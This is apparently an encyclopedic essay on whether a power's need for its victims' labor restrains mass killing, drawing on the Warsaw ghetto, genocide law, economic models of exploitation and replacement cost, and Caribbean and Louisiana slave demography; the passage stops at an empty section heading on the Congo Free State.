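# Economic dependence on victims' labor as a restraint on mass killing

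## What it means to depend on a victim's labor

A power depends economically on its victims' labor when it lives on the work of a population it could kill. In 1941 German forces let captured Soviet soldiers starve by the hundreds of thousands. In 1942, short of workers, the German authorities put surviving prisoners to work in mines and factories. The change suggests that needing people's work is a reason to keep them alive. It is much less clear how strong that reason is, for whom it holds and how long it lasts, and the same facts fit several answers. The question also applies to slave plantations, prison camps, famines under governments that lived off their peasants, and a possible future economy in which machines do all the work its owners need.

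### The terms

Mass killing is the intentional killing of large numbers of defenseless people, including civilians and captured soldiers. It includes killing people by withholding what they need to live. In *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino defines it similarly as "the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants" and sets a threshold of 50,000 deaths within five years. The threshold lets researchers count cases across countries, but it excludes a camp that killed 20,000 people in a decade and the killing of any group with fewer than 50,000 members.

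Forced labor is work that people do under threat of punishment and have not freely agreed to do. Not all the labor that a power depends on is forced in this sense. Peasants who pay their taxes in grain may work their own fields as they choose, but the government still depends on what they grow.

The dominant power is the state, group or system that holds decisive force over a population. The labor product is what this power gets from a person's work, so a farmer who eats or hides the whole harvest has a labor product of zero. Upkeep is the food, shelter and care that keep a person alive and working. Replacement cost is the money or effort needed to replace a worker who dies, such as the price of a slave or the work of another round of arrests. Rents are income that needs little of the population's labor, such as income from oil, seized land or machines.

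A power depends on a population's labor if it would lose a lot without that labor. The power can depend on the population while depending very little on any one person in it. A mine owner who needs a thousand workers but can replace each one for almost nothing depends heavily on miners but hardly at all on any particular miner. This is why formal models of exploitation treat the cost of replacing a worker separately from what the worker produces. Rents weaken dependence on the whole population, because the income continues when the workers are gone.

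### Four claims about need and killing

Writers often say that a group's usefulness "protected" it. The word conflates four claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that need for labor prevents killing: people whom a power would otherwise have killed stay alive because it wants their work. Few rulers who tax peasants have ever considered killing them all, so the survival of those peasants is no evidence that need for their labor saved them. Evidence for the claim would be a power with both the means and the wish to kill that killed people it could not use, spared similar people it could use, and never killed them later. The claim fails in any case where a power killed workers it plainly still needed.

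Need for victims' labor may only postpone killing until the harvest is in or replacements arrive, rather than prevent it. An order setting a date for the killing would be evidence of postponement, as would a rise in deaths soon after the need ends. If the victims go on living after the need ends, their killing was not merely postponed. But many of the regimes fell before the need ended. A prisoner still at work when an enemy army opened the camp would be alive in either case, and only documents about the regime's later plans can help distinguish postponement from prevention.

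Selection by fitness for work means feeding or sparing those who can work and starving or killing those who cannot. The need for labor then affects who dies but may barely change how many. If the stock of food is fixed, extra bread for workers comes out of everyone else's rations. Evidence of selection would be a lower death rate among workers than among people of the same age and health, in the same place, who had no work. Age and health matter because hunger kills small children and the old first even where nobody is choosing. Equal death rates in a fair comparison would count against selection.

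Last, the need for labor may change only how victims are killed. Prisoners whom guards would have shot in spring may instead be worked to death in a quarry by autumn. The extreme form is extermination through labor, in which prisoners work under conditions meant or known to kill them. Death rates in the work details close to those of prisoners marked for killing would support the claim that only the method changed, particularly if officials received reports of the deaths and left conditions as they were. A fall in the prisoners' death rate to roughly that of free workers in the same trade would refute it.

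Several of these can hold in one camp at once, for different prisoners or in different months. In every case, the evidence that a power needed certain people must be independent of the fact that it let them live, or the explanation is circular. Such evidence could include prices, requests for workers, or orders that a factory could not fill. The people who need the labor are also often not the ones who decide about the killing. A factory manager's shortage of workers restrains a police chief only if the police chief has some reason to listen to the manager.

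### Deliberate elimination and lethal neglect

Deliberate elimination is killing or starving people so that they cease to exist. Lethal neglect is knowingly letting people die because keeping them alive does not seem worth the resources. The need for labor affects the two differently. If a power wants to be rid of a people, the value of their work protects them only as long as it outweighs that wish. A power that is merely indifferent may have no reason to feed them except their work. Once the work loses its value, they can die because food stops being sent, without anyone deciding to kill them.

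Three tests help to tell the two apart: what the officials intended, what they foresaw, and who controlled food and exit.

One way to judge intention is to ask how officials would have regarded the victims' survival. The policy was elimination if they would have seen survival as its failure, and neglect if they would have been indifferent. Foresight depends on what officials knew from ration tables, death reports and doctors' warnings. It does not separate elimination from neglect, since both involve knowing, but without it the deaths look more like the result of a blunder. Control bears more on responsibility than on motive. A government that sends no grain to a district has less control over whether people there live if they can buy food elsewhere or leave than if it has closed the roads. When one authority holds all the food and guards the only gate, it is very hard to describe its failure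 to feed people as anything other than killing.

The sociologist Helen Fein's *Genocide by Attrition* (1997) describes a case in which the tests give different answers. In October 1941 about a hundred German public health, military and SS doctors met to discuss typhus in the Warsaw ghetto, where the occupiers had walled in the city's Jews. The chairman told them that the simplest remedy would be to give the people enough to eat, but that the war made this impossible, so the choice was between starving the Jews inside the ghetto and shooting those who left it. The doctors applauded. Only a Warsaw health official named Hagen insisted on "bread, coal, and soap".

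German officials fully foresaw the deaths and had full control over the conditions that caused them, but historians disagree about whether they intended them. On one view, the doctors who had pressed for a sealed ghetto wanted to stop an epidemic, and mass starvation was an unintended result of a measure that they expected to be short. Fein answers that this view mistakes an intermediate cause for the underlying one, which is that virtually all the German officials had already put Jews outside their "universe of obligation", the people to whom they thought they owed anything. That seems to explain why so few argued for sending food. It does not quite establish that the doctors of 1941 were aiming at death, because an official can feed people to whom he feels no obligation if he has a use for them. But it is enough for lethal neglect, and people excluded in this way live only as long as they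 are useful or cheap to keep.

### What the law covers

The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention lists five acts that amount to genocide when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Article II(c), the most relevant to starvation and overwork, covers deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", whether total or partial.

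International courts have given examples of conditions that fall under the article, and the Case Matrix Network, which collects case law on international crimes, compiles the main passages. The examples include a subsistence diet, withheld medical care, expulsion from homes and "excessive work or physical exertion". Working a group to death can therefore fall under the article even if the work was profitable. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone died. In the 2016 judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, the trial judges held that without direct evidence of purpose, a court may consider the objective probability that the conditions would destroy part of the group, based on the nature of the conditions, how long they lasted and how vulnerable the people were. In a 1999 case, the Rwanda tribunal found the deprivation too brief and too limited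 to meet the standard.

A labor camp is an awkward case for this article because its commandant can always claim that its real purpose was output. When the International Court of Justice infers genocidal intent from conduct, it asks whether that intent is the only reasonable inference. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic notes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that the Court also still demands "fully conclusive" evidence, which in its earlier genocide cases effectively meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

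The difficulty arose in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), in which the International Court of Justice for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide, by nine votes to six, over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya in 2017. According to an online guide, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenters thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of what Myanmar's forces did. A government on trial over a labor camp could likewise offer exploitation as an alternative explanation.

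It is less clear how the Court dealt with conditions of life. Khaled Elmahmoud, in *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (2026), a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, reads the judgment as finding that nobody had shown the conditions imposed on the Rohingya to be objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group. The online guide is hard to reconcile with this reading. It lists only one of the four alleged kinds of genocidal act as unproved, and the paragraph it cites is from the Court's discussion of measures to prevent births.

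Extermination, a crime against humanity, covers victims whom the Genocide Convention leaves out, such as peasants, political prisoners or the inhabitants of a town. This matters for labor because a power that sorts people by usefulness often sorts them by class or strength, and the Convention protects neither kind of group. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, quoted in the *Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, extermination includes intentionally imposing living conditions, for example by cutting off food and medicine, that are "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". The accused must have killed at least one person, as part of a mass killing of civilians and within a widespread or systematic attack on them. Lethal neglect is also closer to extermination than to genocide, because a prosecutor need not show an aim to destroy a group, only that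 the accused meant to subject large numbers of people to conditions likely to kill them.

### Genocide by attrition

The idea behind Article II(c) goes back to Raphael Lemkin, the jurist who coined the word "genocide" in 1944. Lemkin wrote that genocide "does not necessarily mean the immediate destruction of a nation" and could consist of a coordinated attack on the foundations of a group's life. Fein calls the slow form genocide by attrition. A state strips a group of its rights and then of its land, cattle, property or jobs, and many people in the group die of hunger, cold and disease. Attrition can kill very large numbers of people even where a regime also kills directly. Fein, relying on the historian Raul Hilberg, puts deaths from hunger and disease in the ghettos at about 700,000, or 13.7 percent of the Jews who died in the Holocaust. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Crimes in World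 War Two*, which also counts people who starved outside the ghettos, gives a range of 700,000 to 1.1 million.

Fein's other two cases point to different conclusions about labor. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, cut the country off from most foreign aid and drove the townspeople into the fields. They depended on farm labor about as much as any government could. Yet by Fein's figures, about 885,000 Khmer died of starvation and disease while the regime exported food. A quarter of the displaced Khmer townspeople died, compared with 15 percent of the Khmer peasants.

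In southern Sudan, between 1983 and 1993, the government and its allies wanted oil and cattle more than labor. Prospectors had found oil in the south in 1980. Militias armed by the government took between half a million and a million cattle from the Dinka, the largest southern people, who then starved while Sudan exported sorghum. One analyst quoted by Fein blames the famine on the Dinka's wealth, not their poverty. Southerners also counted at least 75,000 Dinka children sold into slavery in the north, but the price of a child fell from 60 pounds sterling to 10 between February and April 1988. Replacements were then so cheap that a buyer had little reason to keep any one child alive.

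Fein concedes that nobody can prove that Sudan's government planned to eliminate the Dinka, but accuses it of at least "malign neglect". Fein charges it outright with genocide against the Nuba, a people of central Sudan against whom the authorities declared a holy war in 1992. The concept therefore covers both elimination and neglect. This breadth suits Fein's purpose, which is to raise the alarm before anyone can establish intent. But it makes the effect of needing victims' labor harder to study, because that need affects elimination and neglect so differently.

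### What each kind of evidence can show

From December 1940 to April 1941, the German economic authorities refused to supply food to the Warsaw ghetto, claiming that hunger would make the Jews spend their hidden wealth. Historians call the supporters of this policy "attritionists". Their opponents, the "productionists", wanted to bring in German private capital so that the ghetto could work and pay for its own food. The productionists won a high-level debate in April 1941, convened by Hans Frank, the German governor in occupied Poland. The prospect of gaining from Jewish labor changed policy in this case, though only in one place. The archives also record only the motives that officials were willing to write down, and an official who wanted to feed people for other reasons would have had good reason to talk about output.

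Mortality records show how many people died but not the motives of the officials responsible. After the productionists' victory, the official figures for the ghetto's exports rose, but so did the monthly death rate, which began to fall only in May 1942. By July, when the mass deportations started, about one in five of the ghetto's Jews had already died. The minutes of the April debate alone would suggest a better outcome. The recorded causes of death are unreliable because wagons collected most of the dead from the streets and took them to mass graves after a simple tally. Refugees also kept arriving, so a rise in deaths does not always mean a rise in the death rate.

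Statistical comparisons can find a pattern across hundreds of towns or dozens of countries that no single archive could reveal, but they do not show the decisions behind it. If Jews with skilled trades survived more often, officials may have spared them for their skills, or skilled workers may have had more money for food and more friends outside. Comparisons that draw only on a catalog of mass killings also leave out any town or country where the need for labor prevented a killing altogether.

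## Formal models of when a ruler exploits and when it kills

A formal model can also cover the places that catalogs of mass killings leave out, because it specifies what a ruler would do under any conditions, including those that lead to no killing. The drawback is that these models assume rulers want only income.

### Rents, work and revolt

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models a country with two groups, one of which holds power. In each period, the country receives rents of R, for example from oil, no matter who is alive. Each person's labor adds β to the country's income, so N people produce βN.

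In each period, people first produce income. The ruling group then announces how it will divide the income, and both groups decide whether to fight, with peace only if both choose it. A war destroys an amount d of the income. The winner takes what is left, holds power, and decides how many of the losers to kill. The next period begins with the survivors. Everyone values next period's income at a fraction δ of its value now, so a ruler with δ close to 1 is patient.

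After winning a war, the ruling group has an incentive to kill members of the weaker group. It has to give that group enough to keep it from revolting, and every survivor adds to the group's strength in the next war. Killing also leaves the same rents to be shared among fewer people. But the ruling group loses β in every later period for each person killed.

If nothing limits how many people a winner can kill, peace requires that

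R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβN_j

where N_j is the size of the ruling group. The formula is easier to follow if each group's chance of winning a war equals its share of the population. It then compares what the weaker group could expect from a revolt, in which the winner kills all the losers and keeps everything, with what that group's work will yield from the next period on. If the work is worth more, the ruler can buy the group off with part of its own product and keep the rest. If the revolt is worth more, the ruler would have to pay these people more than they produce, and is better off without them.

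With 50 people in each group, war damage of 50 and a δ of 0.95, the right-hand side is (50 − 100) × 0.05 + 0.95 × 50, or 45, when β is 1, so peace can survive fairly large rents. The threshold falls to 6.75 when β is 0.1, and to 2.5 when β is 0, where only the damage from war still restrains either group. A country with rents of 20 is therefore peaceful when β is 1 but not when it is 0.1, though only the value of a person's work has changed. The weaker group there could expect an average of 35 per period from revolting and 47.5 from its work when β is 1, compared with about 11.4 and 4.75 when β is 0.1. In this model, automation would lower β.

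The result depends on patience, as the thresholds for the same two groups show:

| Labor product per person (β) | Highest rents compatible with peace, δ = 0.95 | Highest rents compatible with peace, δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 6.75 | 19 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 20 |

When the discount factor δ is 0.6, higher worker productivity makes peace harder to keep. It increases what a group loses later by killing the workers, but also what it can seize today, and an impatient group cares mostly about today. With equal groups, higher productivity makes peace easier to keep only if δ is above two thirds. If a period is a year, that threshold is a discount rate of 50 percent, which seems extreme for a settled government but perhaps not for one that expects to fall. The length of a period matters too, since an annual δ of 0.95 compounds to about 0.6 over ten years. The claim that valuable labor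 protects people therefore applies to rulers who expect to stay in power long enough to benefit from it.

The game has several equilibria, and war and mass killing can occur even if the two sides agree on the one with the largest total income.

The comparison changes when something outside the country, such as the threat of foreign intervention, limits how many people a winner can kill. Exploitation then beats killing as long as rents, R, are below the damage from war, d. Suppose that neither side can finish off the other, so a revolt leads to a war in every period. A group that wins in proportion to its numbers can expect its share of what each war leaves. With β at 1, rents of 30 and damage of 50, half the population can expect half of 80, or 40 per period. Its work yields 50, so the ruler can hand over 40 and keep 10, and would lose by killing anyone. If rents rise to 70, the same group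 can expect 60 from fighting, which is more than it produces, so each of its members becomes a net cost to the ruler.

Esteban and his coauthors found that tightening a cap on killing can strengthen the incentive to kill, because a winner who cannot remove the other group entirely may still want it smaller. Rules that force a ruler to share more have a similar effect. In the first version of *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) assumed that a group's minimum share of public spending depends on its size. Forcing a "bad" regime to treat a minority better could then lead to massacres, since each death frees up more money. Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, concludes that nobody can judge such interventions without looking at the country's economic structure and social divisions. The argument is logically sound but somewhat unreliable as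 policy advice, because it assumes that the outside power can enforce the sharing rule but cannot stop the killing.

The published paper predicts that mass killings are most likely where rents are large, labor productivity is low, the population is polarized and institutions constrain how rents are shared. Its own regressions support the role of oil, gas and diamonds. The 2010 version applies the idea to Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people fled. Oil production was rising, productivity was very low, peace agreements elsewhere in Sudan had raised the prospect of elections, and quick foreign intervention seemed unlikely. These conditions fit the model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, in which the government fought rebels by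 attacking the villages they came from.

### When the weak cannot revolt

In the 2015 model, a ruler kills because the people it spares could take power later. The count in the 2010 version gives this assumption some support: 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 included mass killings, while none of the 23 wars between states did. In a civil war, the losers stay in the country and can claim a share of its income or fight again. But the 2010 version notes that governments in Cambodia, China and the Soviet Union killed on a huge scale without facing any armed opposition. The model also does not cover the Soviet prisoners who starved in German captivity in 1941, because they had no prospect of taking over Germany.

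Esteban and colleagues do not model the case where the weaker group has no power to revolt, but simple accounting is enough to work it out. If the ruler pays each person's upkeep and receives the product of their labor, the ruler gains the difference every year that person lives and nothing once they are dead. A ruler who wants only income will therefore spare people for as long as their labor product exceeds their upkeep.

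People who cannot revolt have no claim on rents, so rents no longer affect whether a ruler gains more by killing them or by exploiting them. Even a ruler with enormous oil wealth could gain by keeping them at work. Losing the power to revolt therefore removes the motive for killing in the published model, but it also removes any reason to give people more than they need to stay alive and working.

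A ruler gains a motive to kill when people's labor produces less than their upkeep costs. Suppose upkeep is 6 a year per person and labor product has dropped from 10 to 5, so each person used to yield 4 a year and now costs 1. At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing 1 a year forever is equivalent to losing 10 today, so the ruler spares people only if every way of getting rid of them costs more than 10 each. Shooting them might cost 15, counting the guards, the foreign trade lost in the outcry and the soldiers who refuse. Cutting off their food might cost only 3, so the ruler does that instead. If shooting cost only 2, the ruler would shoot them. The ruler saves the same 1 a year either way, so the relative costs of the methods decide between lethal neglect and deliberate elimination.

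Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the ruler has no feelings about these people. A ruler who places some value on their lives will keep them alive at a loss, as long as the loss is smaller than that value. A ruler who hates them will kill them even while they are profitable, if the profit is worth less to the ruler than their deaths. This could explain why a regime would kill workers it still needed. Accounts don't record how much a ruler values or hates people, so it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable numbers.

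The other assumption is that the ruler pays the upkeep. People who grow their own food cost the ruler nothing to keep, and a ruler who no longer values their labor may leave them alone. Their cost to the ruler is then the lost use of the land or other resources they live on. If their land would earn the ruler 8 a year without them and they pay 5 in taxes, the ruler loses 3 a year by letting them stay.

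### Scarce labor and coercion

Owners have sometimes freed people whose labor had lost its value, and the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain when. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) starts from Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and were serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was at war for much of that time and needed a large army. It could not pay the soldiers from taxes, so it gave them estates. But land was plentiful, and a peasant could earn as much on an empty plot as any landlord could afford to pay. Peasants were leaving for the newly conquered lands in the east and southeast, and an estate without peasants yielded nothing, so the government gradually took away their right to move.

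Domar generalized this into a rule that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. With free land and free peasants there are family farms and no landlords, as in the American North. Landlords can live off free land only if someone stops the peasants from leaving.

In this account, people are worth owning because they are scarce. Domar also described how this changes as population grows on a fixed amount of land. Each extra worker adds less output, until that output barely covers the worker's subsistence. A free laborer then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless and they go free, in Domar's phrase, "provided they stay poor".

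The owners have no reason to kill as long as their land earns rent only if somebody farms it. Domar saw that sheep might break this link between rent and labor, since they need a lot of land but few workers. He tentatively suggested that a move from crops to sheep in medieval England could have left workers without employment. Legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400, so there is no sign that flocks expanded after the Black Death.

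The Black Death is the hardest case for the hypothesis. The plague made labor very scarce in England after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar acknowledged this and turned to a political explanation. He argued that estates had probably lost very different shares of their peasants, so the landowners who had lost the most wanted peasants to be free to move, and landowners could not unite.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) offers an explanation that covers both Russia and England. In its model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal more painful, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor the employer. The worker can accept the employer's terms or run. A worker who runs gets whatever life is available elsewhere, minus the harm done by the guns. A worker who stays chooses how hard to work, and harder work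 makes success more likely. The employer pays a wage after a success and may punish the worker after a failure.

Each unit of guns lowers the wage the employer must offer for success by one unit. The employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so guns save more money the harder the worker works. Effort and coercion therefore rise together. If the price of the crop goes up, the employer wants more effort and buys more guns. If the worker's prospects elsewhere improve, effort becomes more expensive and the employer buys fewer guns.

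Scarce labor raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion increases only if the price effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think that workers' better opportunities elsewhere probably mattered more in Western Europe after the Black Death. They suggest that the price effect may have been larger in Eastern Europe, where serfdom tightened as population fell, because workers had few strong cities to flee to and Western buyers wanted the grain. They present this explanation as plausible but have not measured the effects.

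The model does not include killing, so it cannot show whether the need for labor prevents it. It does show that being needed does not guarantee good treatment. A coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from force. Employers in the model use less force when coercion is costly, for instance because the law forbids slavery, when the workers' product sells for less, or when the workers have better prospects elsewhere. Prisoners in a closed camp have no prospects elsewhere, and the law usually allows the guards to use force.

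### The cost of a replacement

In the models so far, each person is either worth keeping or not. An owner can also choose how hard to work someone, and may prefer to work them harder even if they die sooner. *The Optimal Utilization of Slaves* (Canarella and Tomaske 1975) was among the first papers to treat a plantation owner's use of slaves as a formal problem of this kind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the slaves in that model as "machines" whose output depends on payments and force.

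In an invented example, an owner who drives a worker to exhaustion gets 20 a year after upkeep, and the worker dies after 7 years. An owner who gives the same worker more food and rest gets 14 a year for 20 years. The discount rate is 10 percent, and each payment comes at the end of the year.

The first worker is worth about 97 to the owner if driven and 119 if sustained, so sustaining is more profitable when no replacements are available. An owner who can replace the dead indefinitely has to compare replacing a driven worker every 7 years with replacing a sustained one every 20. If each replacement costs C, spreading that cost over the worker's life, with interest, gives 0.205C a year for driven workers and 0.117C for sustained ones. Driving brings in 6 more a year, which covers the extra replacement cost as long as C is below about 68.

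The owner needs labor equally in each of these cases, but the more profitable choice depends on the price of a worker. At a price of 50, driving workers to death earns 9.7 a year net and sustaining them earns 8.1. At 100, driving them to death loses half a unit a year, while sustaining them still earns more than 2. If replacements are free, as they may nearly be for a camp commandant to whom the police keep sending prisoners, driving workers to death earns 20 and sustaining them earns 14.

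The limit is higher for a more impatient owner. At a discount rate of 25 percent, driving workers is more profitable than sustaining them until a replacement costs about 95. An owner who expects to lose the workers within seven years, to an invading army or to emancipation, profits more by driving them, whatever a replacement costs. Their work over the seven years is worth 97 if they are driven and 68 if they are sustained.

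According to a note in Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the price of a slave in a well-organized market comes close to the present value of everything the slave will produce over a lifetime, net of costs. On the invented figures, owners bidding against one another would push the price toward 119, so driving a worker to death would be a heavy loss. It is profitable only when replacements cost the owner much less than they are worth. This happens when new people keep arriving from outside the market, through raids, war or mass arrests, and someone else bears most of the cost of raising them to working age.

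## Slave and concession economies: prices, accounts and death records

The Atlantic slave trade sold planters workers whom others had raised. According to SlaveVoyages, a database of about 36,000 slaving voyages, about 12.5 million people left Africa on slave ships and 10.7 million landed, mostly in the Americas. Caribbean sugar planters depended on enslaved people for nearly all their labor. Yet on most of the sugar islands, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for as long as the trade lasted.

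### Deaths and births in two slave societies

About 2.3 million captives landed in the British Caribbean, almost half of them in Jamaica, according to Statista. B. W. Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986) puts the enslaved population there at 775,000 in 1807 and 665,000 in 1834, the year of formal emancipation. About 400,000 captives went to North America, according to The Nation's *An Atlas of Reckonings*. Literary Hub's *How Empirical Databases Have Changed Our Understanding of Early American Slavery* gives a figure of 458,000, which includes people shipped from the West Indies. By 1860 the United States had almost four million enslaved people.

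| | Captives landed | Enslaved population late in slavery | Yearly change from births and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1.02 million | 311,000 (1834) | −3.6% in 1700–1725, about −0.5% in 1817–1829 |
| United States | 400,000 to 458,000 | almost 4 million (1860) | about +2.3% before the Civil War |

The early Jamaican rate is a rough calculation by the historian Richard Sheridan (1983) from import and census figures. The number of captives landed overstates how many stayed, because merchants shipped almost a quarter of those who arrived between 1702 and 1808 on to other colonies. Using figures corrected for this, Sheridan (1985) estimates in *Doctors and Slaves* that Jamaica's planters took in about 575,000 new laborers during the eighteenth century, while the enslaved population grew by only about 250,000, so deaths must have exceeded births by more than 300,000.

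The growth of the enslaved population in the United States is not evidence of kind treatment. Nearly half of enslaved children there died before the age of 15, compared with 28 percent of white children in the South, and the population grew only because its birth rate was very high. The ban on importing enslaved people, which took effect in 1808, does not explain the growth either, since births had overtaken deaths in the Chesapeake colonies by about 1710.

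### Buying against rearing

Sheridan thinks the low price of captives was probably the chief cause of the excess of deaths. Planters generally believed that an adult cost less to buy than a child cost to raise to working age, and they bought more men than women. Morgan's *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834* (2006) also describes British Caribbean owners before 1807 comparing the cost of buying Africans with the cost of rearing children. These owners were making the replacement calculation described in the previous section.

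Much of the cost of raising enslaved children was the sugar their mothers would otherwise have made. Edward Long, a Jamaican planter and historian, compared estates' sugar output with the growth of their enslaved populations. He concluded that few children would survive on an estate that made as many hogsheads (large barrels) of sugar as it had slaves, because their mothers would have no time to look after them. James Ramsay, a clergyman on St. Kitts, wrote in 1784 that some managers were openly pleased when a woman miscarried, since she would then have "no pretence for indulgence". James Tobin, a former planter who attacked Ramsay in print, denied the cruelty but told the official inquiry into the slave trade that births could not maintain the labor force on sugar estates and that regular imports were necessary.

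An 1805 inventory gives some idea of what owners spent on births. The Jamaican planter John Tharp held 2,990 people, valued at an average of £98 each in local currency. His seven midwives were valued at about £39 on average. The inventory lists one as healthy, five as weak and one as insane. Estates commonly gave the care of mothers and infants to women who could no longer work in the fields.

An enslaved one-year-old in the British islands was worth about 5 to 10 percent of the price of an adult man, much the same ratio as in the United States, and an owner would have taken the child if it had cost him nothing. Judged by how owners would have regarded the infants' survival, these deaths were the result of lethal neglect rather than deliberate elimination.

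### When the supply stopped

Parliament's 1807 ban on the British slave trade is the closest this history comes to an experiment. Owners still needed labor, but they could no longer replace enslaved people who died with new captives from Africa. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, accused most owners of "working out their Slaves in a few years" and predicted that the ban would make preserving them every prudent man's constant concern. James Stephen, another abolitionist, thought the enslaved population could grow naturally only if owners demanded much less work from women and spent more on food and infants, and he came to believe that they would not give up present income to do so.

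Slave prices in the following decades were highest where labor was scarcest. The commissioners who compensated owners at emancipation used average sale prices from 1823 to 1830, about £45 in Jamaica and about £115 in British Guiana, a newer colony with plenty of empty land. The economist Gerald Friedman, in a published comment on Higman, notes that one Jamaican estate valued even people past working, whom it called "hopeless invalids", at a little over £5 each.

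Policies toward enslaved mothers had begun to change before the 1807 ban on the slave trade, partly because the trade was under attack in Britain. A 1788 Jamaican law gave overseers twenty shillings for each child born on an estate. A 1792 law raised this to three pounds for each birth that added to the estate's enslaved population, and it excused women with six living children from hard labor. After 1807 some absentee owners went further. The managers of Lord Penrhyn's estates paid mothers and midwives two dollars each when a child reached one month. The novelist Matthew Lewis, who inherited two Jamaican estates, built a maternity hospital and gave each mother a scarlet girdle with a silver medal for every child. Lewis complained in 1818 that more than 330 enslaved people had only twelve or thirteen children a year.

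The yearly loss in Jamaica fell from about 3.5 percent in the early eighteenth century to about half a percent after 1817. Much of the fall would have happened even if no owner had changed anything, so the higher cost of replacement can explain at most part of it. Most deaths had occurred during "seasoning", the first period after arrival, and there were no new arrivals after 1807. The numbers of men and women also became more equal, which should have raised births.

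The Jamaican registers, which owners had to fill in every three years, allow a better test, because by 1817 the last legal arrivals had been on the island for nine years. In the three years to 1820, owners reported 24,346 births and 25,106 deaths. In the three years to 1829, they reported 21,728 births and 25,137 deaths, in a smaller population. Many infants died without being registered, which lowers both counts. Still, if self-interest made owners more careful during the 1820s, it did not lower the death rate.

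In some respects work got harder for those who remained. Men held nearly all the skilled jobs, so as the number of men fell, women filled the gangs that dug holes for the cane. On York plantation in Jamaica, women's share of the field workers rose from 55 percent in 1778 to 63 percent in 1829. In the newer sugar colonies, such as Trinidad and British Guiana, the share of enslaved people on sugar estates rose from 55 to 71 percent between 1810 and 1830. These colonies had some of the highest slave prices, and their enslaved population fell by 19 percent over the same period, compared with 3 percent in the older sugar colonies outside Jamaica. The comparison is not quite fair, since more than half the enslaved people in Trinidad and British Guiana had been born in Africa and were aging. Still, owners seem to have responded to scarce labor by moving it to sugar, the crop that paid best and killed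 most.

Historians disagree about why births stayed so low. Sheridan argues, much as Stephen did, that owners valued women more for their work than for their children and would not accept a smaller crop. Friedman allows that a change in owners' policy may have improved the balance of births and deaths somewhat after 1807. The historians Herbert Klein and Stanley Engerman give more weight to African custom. They note that mothers in the West Indies typically breastfed for at least two years, about twice as long as in North America, which spaced out births. Morgan blames poor food and the routine of sugar work. Ward's *Demographic trends in late‐slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* (2023) starts from a related dispute over whether enslaved people's conditions had improved before the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32.

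Women may also have refused to have children who would be slaves. Sabrina Park, tried in Jamaica for killing her three-month-old child, told the court that she had worked enough for her master and "would not be plagued to raise the child". It is hard to know how common such refusal was, because most of the testimony about abortion came from planters, who had a motive to blame the women.

Owners were also often not the ones giving orders, because most rural slaves in the British Caribbean belonged to absentees. An owner in England who wanted more births had to rely on overseers. Henry Coor, who spent fifteen years in Jamaica as a millwright, testified that he had often heard overseers on absentee estates say they would rather the children died than lived.

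### Sugar and disease

Differences in crops and disease, as well as low replacement costs, could explain the contrast with the United States. Sugar was the main crop in the Caribbean but a minor one in North America, and the islands had diseases to which newcomers had no resistance.

The historian Richard Dunn compared two estates of similar size, whose records Sheridan summarizes. Mesopotamia, a sugar plantation in Jamaica, had 124 births and 233 deaths between 1799 and 1818. Mount Airy, in Virginia, had 247 births and 128 deaths between 1809 and 1828. Mesopotamia's absentee owner, Joseph Foster Barham, repeatedly wrote to ask why the enslaved population was falling and offered rewards for children raised. Dunn attributed Mesopotamia's low birth rate to heavier labor, worse food and sexual exploitation by white staff.

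Southern Louisiana makes it possible to separate the effect of sugar from most other causes of population decline among enslaved people. Planters there could not buy people from Africa, so they bought them at market prices from older slave states such as Virginia. In the 1850s the enslaved population of the sugar parishes would have shrunk by about 13 percent without these purchases, while the country's enslaved population grew by 23 percent. A shortage of children accounts for a little over half of this gap, and extra deaths among older children and adults account for the rest. Cotton parishes in the same malaria belt had no shortage of children. Sugar planters bought about two men for every woman because they wanted strength. In the grinding season, when the mills ran day and night, people worked up to eighteen hours a day.

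Louisiana is a difficult case for the simple form of the replacement argument, because planters there paid full price for American-born workers and still ran estates on which deaths exceeded births. Sugar must have been profitable enough to cover the loss. The price does seem to have had some effect, since a loss of 13 percent in a decade is well below Jamaica's in the early eighteenth century, but some of the difference is again due to the absence of seasoning deaths in Louisiana.

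Barbados avoided this result although it was as devoted to sugar as any colony. By 1817 only 7 percent of its enslaved people were African-born, women outnumbered men, and births exceeded deaths. Higman finds that its planters got relatively little working time out of their strongest gangs and kept up output partly by sending children into the fields very young. Sugar was deadly when combined with a steady supply of new adults, mostly men, from outside.

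### Rubber in the Congo Free State

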